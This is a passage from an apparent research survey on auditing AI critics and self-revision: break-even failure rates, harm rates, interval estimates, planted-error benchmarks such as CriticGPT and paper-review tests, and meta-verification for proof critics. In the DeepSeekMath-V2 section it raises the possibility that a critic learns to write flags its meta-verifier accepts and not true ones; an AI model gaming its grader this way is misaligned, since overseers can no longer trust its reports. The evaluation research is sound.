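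Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate $p$, $r$ and $d$ before anyone switches a critic on. They tried this with the Qwen agent on ALFWorld, the simulated household in which agents usually fail. The pilot gave a recovery rate of about 12% and a harm rate of about 56%, so the break-even failure rate is

$$\frac{0.56}{0.12+0.56}\approx 0.82$$

The agent failed 89% of the pilot tasks, which is above the 82% threshold, so the rule predicts a gain. With the unrounded failure rate of 89.3%, the predicted gain is $0.893\times0.12-0.107\times0.56$, or about 4.7 points, which matches the gain measured in the pilot.

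The exact match is not evidence for the rule, because the formula only rearranges the counts that produced the rates. Testing the rule requires using rates from one set of tasks to predict the result on another. In the full evaluation of 202 tasks, the agent failed even more often, 94.2% of the time, and the pilot's rates would predict a gain of about 8 points. Undoing the agent's last action gained at most 2.1 points, and a warning message gained at most 2.8. The pilot's rates correctly predicted a gain but greatly overestimated its size.

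Reitich tested this kind of prediction more carefully with arithmetic problems, which one model solved again after reading another model's solution. Rates from two batches predicted final accuracy on a third with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix of difficulty stayed the same. When the third batch had only one difficulty level, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Estimating separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points. A pilot on easy tasks therefore predicts results on hard ones poorly, even with the same models and prompts.

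### Scoring parts of an answer

A long answer can gain one fact and lose another in the same revision, and a single right-or-wrong score doesn't show this. Guo and colleagues therefore divide each answer into requirements, the facts a complete answer must state correctly, including the company, period and unit each number refers to. Their recovery rate is the share of missed requirements that revision adds or corrects, and the damage rate is the share of satisfied requirements that revision spoils. The break-even rule stays the same, except that the share of missed requirements replaces the share of wrong answers.

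They used the rule to build a method called Calibrated Answer Repair. A model first inspects the draft without editing it and gives a yes-or-no judgment on each of five kinds of error, such as an omission or a number attached to the wrong year. A statistical model uses these judgments and some features of the text to estimate the share of requirements that the draft misses. If the estimate is below the break-even point, the draft stays as it is. Otherwise the model is told which specific relation to check, where to look, and how much it may edit. It may add up to 80 tokens (short pieces of text) or replace at most two passages that together make up no more than a fifth of the draft.

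Guo and colleagues compared this way of checking with four others, using three open-weight models and three sets of financial questions. All five methods started from the same drafts.

| Method | Missed requirements recovered | Satisfied requirements damaged | Extra model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generic check | 8.1% | 6.7% | 1.00 |
| Three reviews and a majority vote | 9.8% | 5.5% | 3.00 |
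| Separate answers to checking questions | 11.7% | 4.8% | 4.00 |
| Claim-by-claim check with minimal edits | 13.8% | 2.4% | 3.58 |
| Calibrated Answer Repair | 14.6% | 2.1% | 1.54 |

Under the break-even rule, the generic check helps on balance only when drafts miss more than 45% of their requirements. It lowered all three models' accuracy by about half a point on FinQA, a set of numerical questions that their drafts answered correctly 63% to 70% of the time.

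The 2.1% includes all the drafts that the method left alone, so it understates the risk of the method's edits. Among the drafts it sent for repair, the method recovered 20.3% of missed requirements and damaged 5.3% of satisfied ones. Dividing the overall rates by these figures suggests that the drafts sent for repair contained roughly 72% of the missed requirements but only 40% of the satisfied ones. The gate was therefore fairly good at choosing which drafts to revise.

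Removing the edit limit also lowered the method's accuracy on FinQA with the Mistral model from 73.0% to 69.0%, below the 70.2% of the untouched drafts. This is the same problem as the overshooting in the colour game, except that here the reviser rewrites sentences nobody had questioned.

Two annotators also compared 144 pairs of drafts, one revised by the generic check and one by Calibrated Answer Repair, without knowing which method produced which. They looked for new contradictions, over-editing, in which the reviser changes correct content while fixing something else, and misdirected checks, in which it examines the wrong relation or evidence. Calibrated Answer Repair had fewer of all three, and the largest difference was in misdirected checks. The annotators agreed on 88% to 95% of their judgments, depending on the kind of failure.

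The paper gives examples of such failures. One draft gave a company's net sales for 2023 as the figure for 2024. The generic check confirmed that the number appeared in the income statement and left the error in place, which lowers the recovery rate. Another draft correctly stated that spending had risen by 12.4%, from \$1,142 million to \$1,284 million. The check divided the increase by the later figure instead of the earlier one and changed the answer to 11.1%, which raises the damage rate.

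A language model decided whether each answer met each requirement. Its decisions matched those of human judges in 91.8% of 400 cases. That agreement is high enough to distinguish 6.7% damage from 2.1%, but it leaves the difference between 2.4% and 2.1% in doubt.

### What net accuracy hides

Revision procedures with similar net results can behave very differently. In Zhang's study, OLMo-3-7B answered 533 maths problems correctly both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The program kept the old answer unless the model's output explicitly requested a change. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell only from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but revision corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones, any of which a user might have relied on.

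A large net gain can also come with more harm. The training method in *ReCrit* raised the net gain a 9-billion-parameter model got from criticism from 0.1 to 9.0 points, averaged over three sets of science questions. The share of questions on which criticism spoiled a right answer also rose, from 2.7% to 4.6%. When training rewarded only the final answer, corrections and spoiled answers both rose by about a percentage point, so the net gain hardly changed even though the training had affected both.

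Accuracy before and after revision can sometimes set limits on the harm. Reitich calculates these limits for a 2024 experiment in which Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 school maths problems. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers had been wrong at first, so revision must have spoiled between eight and 17 right ones, and the recovery rate could have been anything from zero to 100%. In a second procedure, the experimenters used the answer key to stop the model from revising right answers, and the total rose to 195. The harm rate there was zero by design, so it is not evidence of how the model would behave without the key.

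Revision can appear harmful when a scoring program can't read the revised answers, for instance because the model reached its length limit. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), revising seemed to hurt when the prompts often caused this problem during revision. After the researchers repaired the prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, so revising seemed to help, even though the models and tasks were the same. An audit should therefore count unreadable answers separately, both before and after revision. Llama 3.1 8B's gain of 25.5 points calls for the same caution. Its starting score of 17.4% is far below what that model usually achieves on those problems, so something in the set-up of the first attempt may have held it back.

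A harm rate also combines the effect of the flags with the effect of asking for a revision at all. Reitich separated the effect of outside material from that of revision, using 357 short Python programs that Llama 3.2 had written and that already passed their tests. When asked to revise them with no outside material, the model broke 28 (about 8%). When it also received related material from another model, it broke 100 (about 28%), so the material added about 20 percentage points. The material wasn't a critique, but the same comparison would work for one. Starting only from right answers is an efficient way to measure harm, but it can't show how many wrong answers the material would have repaired.

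The wording of the request also affects how much harm a critic does. Zhang gave 11 models five versions of the instruction to reconsider, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep an answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. All five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, though the neutral version lowered it least. The more forceful instructions to change an answer produced more harmful changes than helpful ones. A harm rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of critic, reviser, prompt and set of tasks, and a team that changes any of these has to measure it again.

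### Why severity needs its own measure

The harm rate counts every spoiled answer equally. In the file example, blocking a few legitimate files would count as one harmed answer if the original function had been sound. Deleting the path conversion was much worse because it exposed `/etc/passwd`, but it doesn't add to the harm rate. The function was already wrong, and the four groups don't distinguish a wrong answer that gets worse from one that stays the same.

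Zhang suggests a weight $\lambda$ for the cost of a spoiled answer relative to the value of a repaired one. The break-even failure rate then becomes

$$\frac{\lambda d}{r+\lambda d}$$

In the example with 1,000 answers, weighting a spoiled answer three times as heavily as a repaired one would raise the break-even failure rate from 11% to 27%. Zhang's experiments use only $\lambda=1$, and any single weight treats all spoiled answers alike, so a percentage that is off by about one point counts as much as an expense that is a thousand times too large because the reviser wrote "million" for "thousand".

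A fuller audit would score how bad each answer's errors are before and after revision, including answers that were wrong to begin with. It could then report the average and the largest increase in this score next to the harm rate. In the colour game, the score is the distance to the target. In code, it might depend on whether a fault exposes data, stops the program or only annoys a user. Scoring involves judgment, so the team should set the scoring rules before it sees the results.

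### Zero harms in twenty cases

Suppose that a team tests a critic on 20 right answers and none of them becomes wrong. The observed harm rate is zero, but the true rate may be well above that. If the true rate is $d$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in 20 cases is $(1-d)^{20}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

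The test therefore can't rule out a harm rate of nearly 14%. In the example with 900 right and 100 wrong answers, a critic with that rate would spoil about 125 right answers and repair 40 wrong ones. To show with the same confidence that the harm rate is below 5%, the team would need 59 right answers with no harm, and to show that it is below 1%, 299. When no harm is observed, the upper bound on the harm rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

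The usual formula for error bars fails here because it relies on the central limit theorem, which treats averages as if they followed a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that these error bars have zero width when every case has the same outcome. A team that observed no harm would report a harm rate of 0%, plus or minus zero. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time in Bowyer et al.'s simulations. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, the latter a Bayesian method, did best on data with two outcomes.

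The precision of a harm rate estimate depends on the number of right first answers, not the number of tasks. If the agent fails 89% of the time, a pilot of 50 tasks contains only about five successes that the critic could turn into failures. The ALFWorld pilot's figures are consistent with three such runs that had 16 successes in total and lost nine of them. The 95% Wilson interval for nine out of 16 is 33% to 77%. With the recovery rate fixed at 12%, the break-even failure rate could then be anywhere between 73% and 87%, and the agent's actual failure rate was 89%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the recovery rate is also an estimate and repeated runs on the same tasks aren't independent. With a very accurate model, the recovery rate is hard to estimate instead, because 100 tasks at 95% accuracy give only five wrong answers.

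## Auditing flags against known errors and human ratings

Calculating a false-flag rate requires knowing which flags are correct. Inserting a fault on purpose is one way to know what and where it is.

### Planting an error

In a planted-error audit, the auditor starts with an answer they have good reason to believe is right, such as a repaired file function that resolves symbolic links and compares directories with `commonpath`. The auditor changes the comparison back to `startswith`, then records the altered line, the resulting fault (the function opens `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`) and the correct repair. The critic reviews the altered function without seeing this record.

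The auditor first checks whether any flag describes the planted fault. A complaint about the right line isn't enough, so a critic that only calls `startswith` slow has missed the fault. The auditor can also use the record to score the flag's location and the direction of its suggested revision. The auditor then reads every other flag and decides whether it is true, trivial or false. This takes longer, and some audits leave it out. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, counts a review as successful if any passage the critic marks matches a planted error, so extra false flags don't lower the score.

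### How contractors tested CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT on GPT-4 in 2024, so its results are dated, but their audit used both known errors and human ratings. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and explained each one as if they had just found it in code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and tried to write bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

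The raters then saw four critiques of the same code side by side, along with the description of the bug, but not who or what had written each critique. They answered six questions about each one on a scale from 1 to 7: whether it pointed out the described bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, whether it contained at least one nitpick, whether it contained at least one fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was compared with the others.

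The questions are separate because a critique can find a serious bug and also make a false claim. CriticGPT's full critique of the file function is a mild example. Besides flagging `startswith`, it warned that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, although read-only access is, if anything, safer. It also objected to printing an error message. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated these other issues. On their form, the critique would score well for finding the security hole and poorly for nitpicks.

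However, the form records only whether a critique contains at least one fake problem, so a critique with one false flag can get the same score as one with five. The ratings therefore can't give a false-flag rate.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. Raters also preferred the models' critiques of this code to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues also tested natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already reported. For these bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did.

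### Why longer critiques found more and invented more

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the planted bug, but also to include a nitpick or an invented bug. A critic that reports its weaker suspicions will therefore include more real bugs and more false ones than a critic that reports only its most confident suspicions. McAleese and colleagues thought unassisted contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and less because they didn't know particular libraries or because the bugs were difficult.

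They then built a search method that lets the user choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic. The program forces the critic to start a new comment by inserting the marker that opens a quotation from the code. It generates four continuations and keeps the two that a reward model, trained to predict the contractors' overall ratings, scores highest. It then forces another comment onto each of those two. Four rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

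$$R + w\,n$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $n$ the number of passages the critique comments on, and $w$ a weight that the user sets. A larger $w$ favours longer critiques, which catch more and invent more. McAleese and colleagues tried four weights, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments, and used four for the standard version of CriticGPT.

They did not know which setting was best for training ChatGPT. Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which was too expensive.

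### What people did with the critic's output

In the human-machine teams, contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often left its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, though more than critiques by people working alone. No setting of the search method matched this combination.

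Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people in 60.4% of comparisons, about the same as for CriticGPT alone. Removing false flags therefore did not noticeably raise the overall preference, which suggests that an overall rating is a poor way to detect them. People also did not remove every false flag. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

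### Planting errors in scientific papers

More recent audits use language models to plant the errors, which allows tests of far longer documents. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A program first finds places where an error could go, such as equations, proofs and descriptions of experiments. A language model then writes a faulty replacement and explains why it is wrong. A program discards replacements that change nothing or break the formatting, and a second model discards those that look like typos or aren't errors. The program then inserts the rest.

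A flag counts as a catch if it quotes the altered text and the model that wrote the errors judges that the flag describes the error planted there. If a planted number contradicts a table, a critic that notices the contradiction but quotes only the table would get no credit.

The best system was OpenAIReview (an open-source reviewer from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, not from OpenAI) running on GPT-5.5. It reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 24 papers to compare it with the same model given the whole paper and a single prompt.

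| Planted error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Local change to an equation | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning in a proof | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the advantage of such systems mainly to the fact that they raise more comments, an effect McAleese and colleagues also saw with CriticGPT. Reviewer3, a commercial system that reports only a few high-priority comments, caught 26.5% of the errors. Six models under OpenAIReview together caught 83.3%, but combining their reviews would also combine their false flags, which Nguyen and colleagues did not count.

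The researchers could not count false flags from the planted errors alone, because a flag on an untouched passage may be false or may identify a mistake that was already in the paper. Some of the planted errors were also doubtful. One researcher checked 40 of them and judged 33 to be valid errors, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. Scoring against the planted errors therefore penalizes a critic for correctly ignoring a change that is not an error.

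Nguyen and colleagues also ran OpenAIReview, with a different model, as a public website. Users voted on only 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw, and 283 of the votes were negative. A language model sorted the downvoted comments by probable reason, classing 109 as false, 49 as trivial, and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. Downvotes are therefore a poor substitute for checking the flags.

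### Testing on sound answers

A critic that flags everything gets a perfect score on an audit that uses only faulty answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to check 237 step-by-step physics solutions, 107 of which contained an error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97.2% of the faulty solutions, more than any other model, but it also flagged 92% of the sound ones. Claude Fable 5 flagged fewer of the faulty solutions, 72.6%, but only 4% of the sound ones.

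Correct answers make the best comparison when they closely resemble the faulty ones. The planted faults in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) are answers that rely on an outdated clause, each paired with a matching correct answer. When Qwen 14B had both versions of the document, it caught 13 of 42 faults for the right reason, but it also flagged 18 of the 42 correct answers. Without the matched answers, the 31% catch rate might look like modest skill.

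In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how false alarms accumulate when a critic reads the same work several times. The test used 110 short programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. One reading by the critic blocked 10.7% of the defective programs. Over eight readings, the critic blocked 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones at least once. Twenty readings by three families of models blocked 48.2% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

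If ten of every hundred programs were defective, the eight readings would block about three of the defective programs and 14 of the correct ones. Some of those three blocks might not identify the actual defect, because Dong counted any blocking complaint about a defective program, whatever fault it described.

Answers that are supposed to be sound also need checking. Dong ran 20 supposedly correct programs that the critic had flagged on the inputs mentioned in the flags. Two programs' results differed from the reference solution's, nine programs' results matched, and the flags on the other nine mentioned no usable input. In Dong's studies of research data and reported results, some flags on supposedly clean items exposed real mistakes Dong had made in building them. *MMPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of flawed questions with text and images, also found defects in source items that were supposed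 to be correct. If an audit counts such flags as false, it measures the auditor's mistakes as well as the critic's.

In an earlier example, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a false flag. But at least some of the "flawless" answers had faults that nobody had recorded.

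### Planted faults and natural ones

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, avoided part of the problem by using different material for each measurement. Their GPT-5-based checker looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers, and a second pass removes flags it judges false. To measure how often the flags were right, the researchers read all 316 flags on 60 real papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers to measure how many mistakes the checker found, and it caught 60.0%.

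The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers. It is tempting to multiply this by the share of flags that were right and divide by the share of mistakes found, which gives

$$\frac{4.66\times0.832}{0.600}\approx 6.5$$

real mistakes per paper. But this assumes that the checker finds natural mistakes as often as planted ones, which nobody measured. The 83.2% is also from papers on which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, and flags on other papers may be less reliable.

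In the CriticGPT test, the planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than the natural ones, partly because someone had already caught every natural bug in the set. Before McAleese and colleagues added the search method, training on planted bugs had also taught CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. An audit that used only planted bugs would barely detect this omission.

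Other planted faults are easier to detect because they don't fit the surrounding text, so a critic could flag them without understanding the science. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of automated peer review, raters examined 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers and found that 34% did not flow coherently from one sentence to the next.

Making the faults look natural doesn't solve this completely. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of the model-written programs for human work. But the model mostly produced tidy, textbook-style mistakes, especially wrong conditions and boundary errors, while real students' mistakes were messier and more varied. Nguyen and colleagues raise a related concern that, because language models wrote the errors in their own benchmark, these may be the kinds of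 error that language models can easily detect.

The share of faults a model catches also depends on how hard the auditor makes them to find. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations altered at three levels of difficulty. On one set of documents, the models caught 73.6% to 93.0% of the medium alterations but 36.5% to 60.6% of the hard ones. A single recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the faults.

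McAleese and colleagues also studied naturally occurring bugs that were very hard to find. They gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. Critiques from an early critic without the search method made no significant difference to the contractors' accuracy, so success on planted bugs did not carry over to the cases where people most needed help. The researchers had needed many ChatGPT attempts to collect suitable pairs, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs that remained.

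### Matching flags to experts' error lists

Another option is to collect natural mistakes and have experts list them. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* for 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. The experts marked the first fatal error, which invalidates the whole argument, and any recoverable errors before it, such as a slip in notation. They read past the first error because a model's proof often contains a small error before the fatal one.

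A critic's flag matches the experts' list of errors only if it names the same step, gives materially the same reason, and is supported by the text of the proof. Before the fatal error, a flag on a step the experts didn't mark counts as false. The experts stopped listing mistakes after the fatal error, so a later flag doesn't count as false merely because it isn't on the list. Another model compares the flags with the list, and it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

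GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting correctly rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score fell to 55.1 when the explanation was also graded. A critique earns full marks for finding all the relevant errors without significant false flags, 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing some lesser errors or adding a few false flags, and 0.5 for a correct rejection that misses the fatal error. GPT-5.5's correct rejections therefore earned about 0.75 on average. The 55.1 is still a generous measure of the flags, because critiques that missed the fatal error got half marks.

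False flags on valid proofs were common. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it treated a conventional omission or an equivalent formulation as a real error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112.

These rates probably don't apply to ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed and left out the easy cases. The experts could also see models' assessments while they worked. They were told to rely on their own judgment, but a persuasive assessment could still have influenced what they listed.

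### Finding the first wrong step

Yeadon and colleagues asked for something narrower than a full list, the first step that states something false. This makes location easy to score but introduces a problem of luck, because a critic that flags a solution and picks a step at random will sometimes be right. Critics that flag more solutions also get more lucky hits. The researchers corrected for this with

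$$\frac{L-L_c}{1-L_c}$$

where $L$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the critic named the correct step, and $L_c$ is the share it would get by flagging the same solutions and choosing the steps at random. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect location.

Without an answer key, the critics named the correct step in 26.1% of faulty solutions on average, for a corrected score of 0.199. Counting a flag one step away as correct raised the raw figure but left the corrected score almost unchanged, at 0.201. The looser rule made lucky hits more common but did not show that the critics' wrong flags were close to the actual error.

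When the researchers then gave the critics the correct final answer, the critics became much better at telling faulty solutions from sound ones, and their average accuracy across the two groups rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. They placed the error at the correct step in 37.9% of faulty solutions, for a corrected score of 0.306. But they could detect many errors just by comparing final answers. A program that did only this would have scored 88.8% on detection without locating any errors. For the 24 solutions that had a correct final answer but an error in the reasoning, giving the critics the answer did not measurably improve detection.

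A further experiment shows how strongly the key influences the flags. Yeadon and colleagues took solutions with wrong final answers and told the critics that those answers were known to be correct. The share of solutions the critics flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true key, and 38.9 points lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a critic had found the exact faulty step without a key. It passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false key, and in two when given the true one.

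A false key can also create false flags. Giving the critic a wrong answer labelled as correct raised the share of 50 sound solutions it flagged by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged solutions, the critic flagged a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of the conclusion, so a reader would see a specific complaint about a correct step. The researchers found an incorrect or physically defective reference answer in 16 of the 99 questions they had examined closely, and they corrected the answers for the questions they kept. If a critic will work without a key, an audit should therefore withhold the key from it and use the key only for scoring.

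### Flags that are on nobody's list

A list of known faults is rarely complete, so a flag that matches nothing on it may still be true. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for code reviewers, therefore reports the share of known defects that a reviewer finds and, separately, the share of its comments that are useful. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) sorts comments into three groups. "Confirmed" comments match a human reviewer's concern, "plausible" ones are factually correct but match no human comment, and "fabricated" ones make a false claim, such as describing a bug that doesn't exist. Counting the plausible comments as false would penalise a critic for noticing more than the human reviewers did.

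Deciding whether a flag that matches no known error is true usually takes an expert, who must see the same version of the work as the critic. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), experts judged 150 comments by automatic code reviewers, but the code they saw included changes made after the comments. They rated 36 comments fully accurate and 80 partly accurate. For 55 of those 80, the experts explained that they gave the lower rating because of a later change, such as one that could have fixed the problem. Counting these 55 raised the share of comments that had identified a real issue from 24% to 60.7%.

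### How far raters agree

Experts and contractors often disagree about flags, especially when they have no recorded fault to check the flags against. CriticGPT's raters agreed more often on whether a critique included the planted bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or covered all the serious problems. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, most of all for ordinary low-rated code with no description of a bug. Critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code were much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this disagreement was why. They also publish a CriticGPT review of an encryption program and warn that at least one comment is invented, but do not say which.

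Annotators agree less often on where an error is than on whether there is one. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the first wrong step. Critics without a key located that step 38.2% of the time on the 19 faulty solutions where the human annotators, a separate review by AI models and the final label all agreed on it, compared with 26.1% overall. The difference suggests that some of the critics' apparent mistakes reflect doubtful labels, although the errors in these 19 solutions may also have been clearer.

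A language model that grades critiques also needs something to compare them with. In *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of earlier models, GPT-4 Turbo scored other models' critiques. Its scores correlated at 0.66 with human ratings when it was given a human-checked reference critique, and at 0.47 when it wasn't. The average for human raters was 0.79.

Lan and colleagues also had people classify the failures in the critiques. A critique of a single answer could miss an error, omit a useful suggestion or give a poor one, call correct content wrong, or contain a mistake of its own. It could also be correct but too complicated, or repetitive and irrelevant. Missed errors and missing or poor suggestions were the most common failures. Good answers were the hardest to critique because nearly half of their errors were subtle, compared with 9% in poor answers. An audit that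 plants only obvious errors in poor answers will therefore overestimate how well a critic handles good ones, where acting on a false flag can also do the most damage.

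## Auditing flags when there is no answer key

An auditor can compare flags with planted errors or experts' error lists. Neither exists for a new proof or the notes from a recent medical appointment. The auditor can still have another model review the flags, require evidence that is easy to check, or ask experts to judge a sample.

### A model that reviews the critic

Meta-verification is a second review that asks whether the issues a critic reported exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used it to train a critic of mathematical proofs. The critic reads a proof, summarises any issues and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with fatal errors. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs in the same way. At first, the critic earned a reward for using the right format and for matching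 the expert's score:

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

Here $s'$ is the critic's score and $s$ is the expert's. The reward doesn't depend on the issues the critic lists, so a critic that gives a flawed proof the correct score of 0 earns the full reward even if it invented every issue.

Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to grade the critic's analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier on those grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the defects it reports are unreasonable and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them hold up, it gets 1, or 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit the defects. The critic's reward became

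$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Shao and colleagues multiply the two terms, so a correct score supported only by invented issues now gets a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. Averaging the terms would have left the same analysis with half the reward.

The meta-verifier's average quality grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic scored proofs as accurately as before. But the training had rewarded the critic for raising that grade. Fewer of the flags may have been false, or the critic may partly have learned to write flags that the meta-verifier accepts. Experts could have distinguished these explanations by grading analyses from before and after the training, but Shao and colleagues report no such comparison.

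Like the ratings of CriticGPT, the averages can't give a false-flag rate, because a grade of 0.5 doesn't show how many flags were false. If every grade is 0, 0.5 or 1, an average of 0.85 means between 15% and 30% of the analyses had some fault, and 0.96 means between 4% and 8% did. Analyses that report no issues raise the average, because the meta-verifier is instructed to accept them even when the proof contains obvious errors. During training, the score reward penalises these missed errors, but it requires an expert's score for the proof. Without that score, meta-verification tests only the flags the critic raised.

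### Labelling new proofs by vote

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became subtler and took people longer to find. For the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human scorers with an automatic procedure. The critic analyses each proof several times. Several meta-reviews then check each analysis that reports issues, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score as its label. If the meta-reviews confirm no issues, the proof is labelled 1. The procedure discards the remaining proofs or passes them to experts.

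Suppose five of eight analyses find nothing wrong with a proof and three give it a 0. Five meta-reviews check each of those three analyses, and a majority confirms two of the three. If the procedure requires two confirmed analyses, the proof is labeled 0, even though most analyses found no fault. This is reasonable if a real fault is easy to miss but easy to confirm once a critic has pointed it out.

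If each meta-review has an independent 20% chance of accepting a false flag, a majority of five accepts it only about 6% of the time. But if the model has wrongly learned that a theorem requires an extra condition, all five reviews will accept a flag for not checking that condition, and so would fifty. This risk is greatest when the critic and the meta-verifier share their training. Shao and colleagues' final critic can do both jobs, so an analysis and its reviews may come from the same model and share its errors. If every analysis misses a fault, the flawed proof gets a label of 1, which can train the next critic to accept the same error.

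Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figure. Their competition results are better outside evidence. Experts accepted the system's complete solutions to five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 problems of the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. Each solution had passed 64 analyses. These results are evidence that the critic was right to approve the finished proofs, but they don't show how many of its flags on earlier drafts were false.

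Repeated reviews sometimes all miss the same mistake. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) describes a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. Nie and colleagues' own system, which also examines a proof in smaller pieces, found it. Changing how a reviewer searches for mistakes may therefore help when repeating the same kind of review doesn't.

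### Flags that come with a witness

Instead of asking a second model for its opinion, an auditor can require every flag to come with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test. Marro and colleagues call a critique valid if it makes a claim and supplies a witness that a checker upholds:

$$\mathrm{Check}_V(w;q,a,B)=\text{upheld}$$

Here $V$ is the checker, $w$ the witness, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer and $B$ the checker's budget of time or effort. The checker can also reject the witness or reach no decision. The definition assumes that the checker never upholds an invalid witness, which neither people nor models can guarantee in practice.

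Marro and colleagues allow three types of claim.

| Claim | Possible witness | Result if the checker upholds it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is incorrect | A counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction within the answer | The answer fails |
| The question is ill-posed | Two incompatible readings of the question, or an undefined term that matters | The question is dropped |
| The answer is too obscure to check | A major claim without justification, or an undefined symbol | The answer fails |

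An answer may be correct even when an audit upholds a flag calling it obscure. Failing an obscure answer may still be fair in a benchmark, where the task includes giving an answer that others can check. A reviser, however, should respond to the flag by explaining the answer more fully, since changing the conclusion may make a correct answer wrong.

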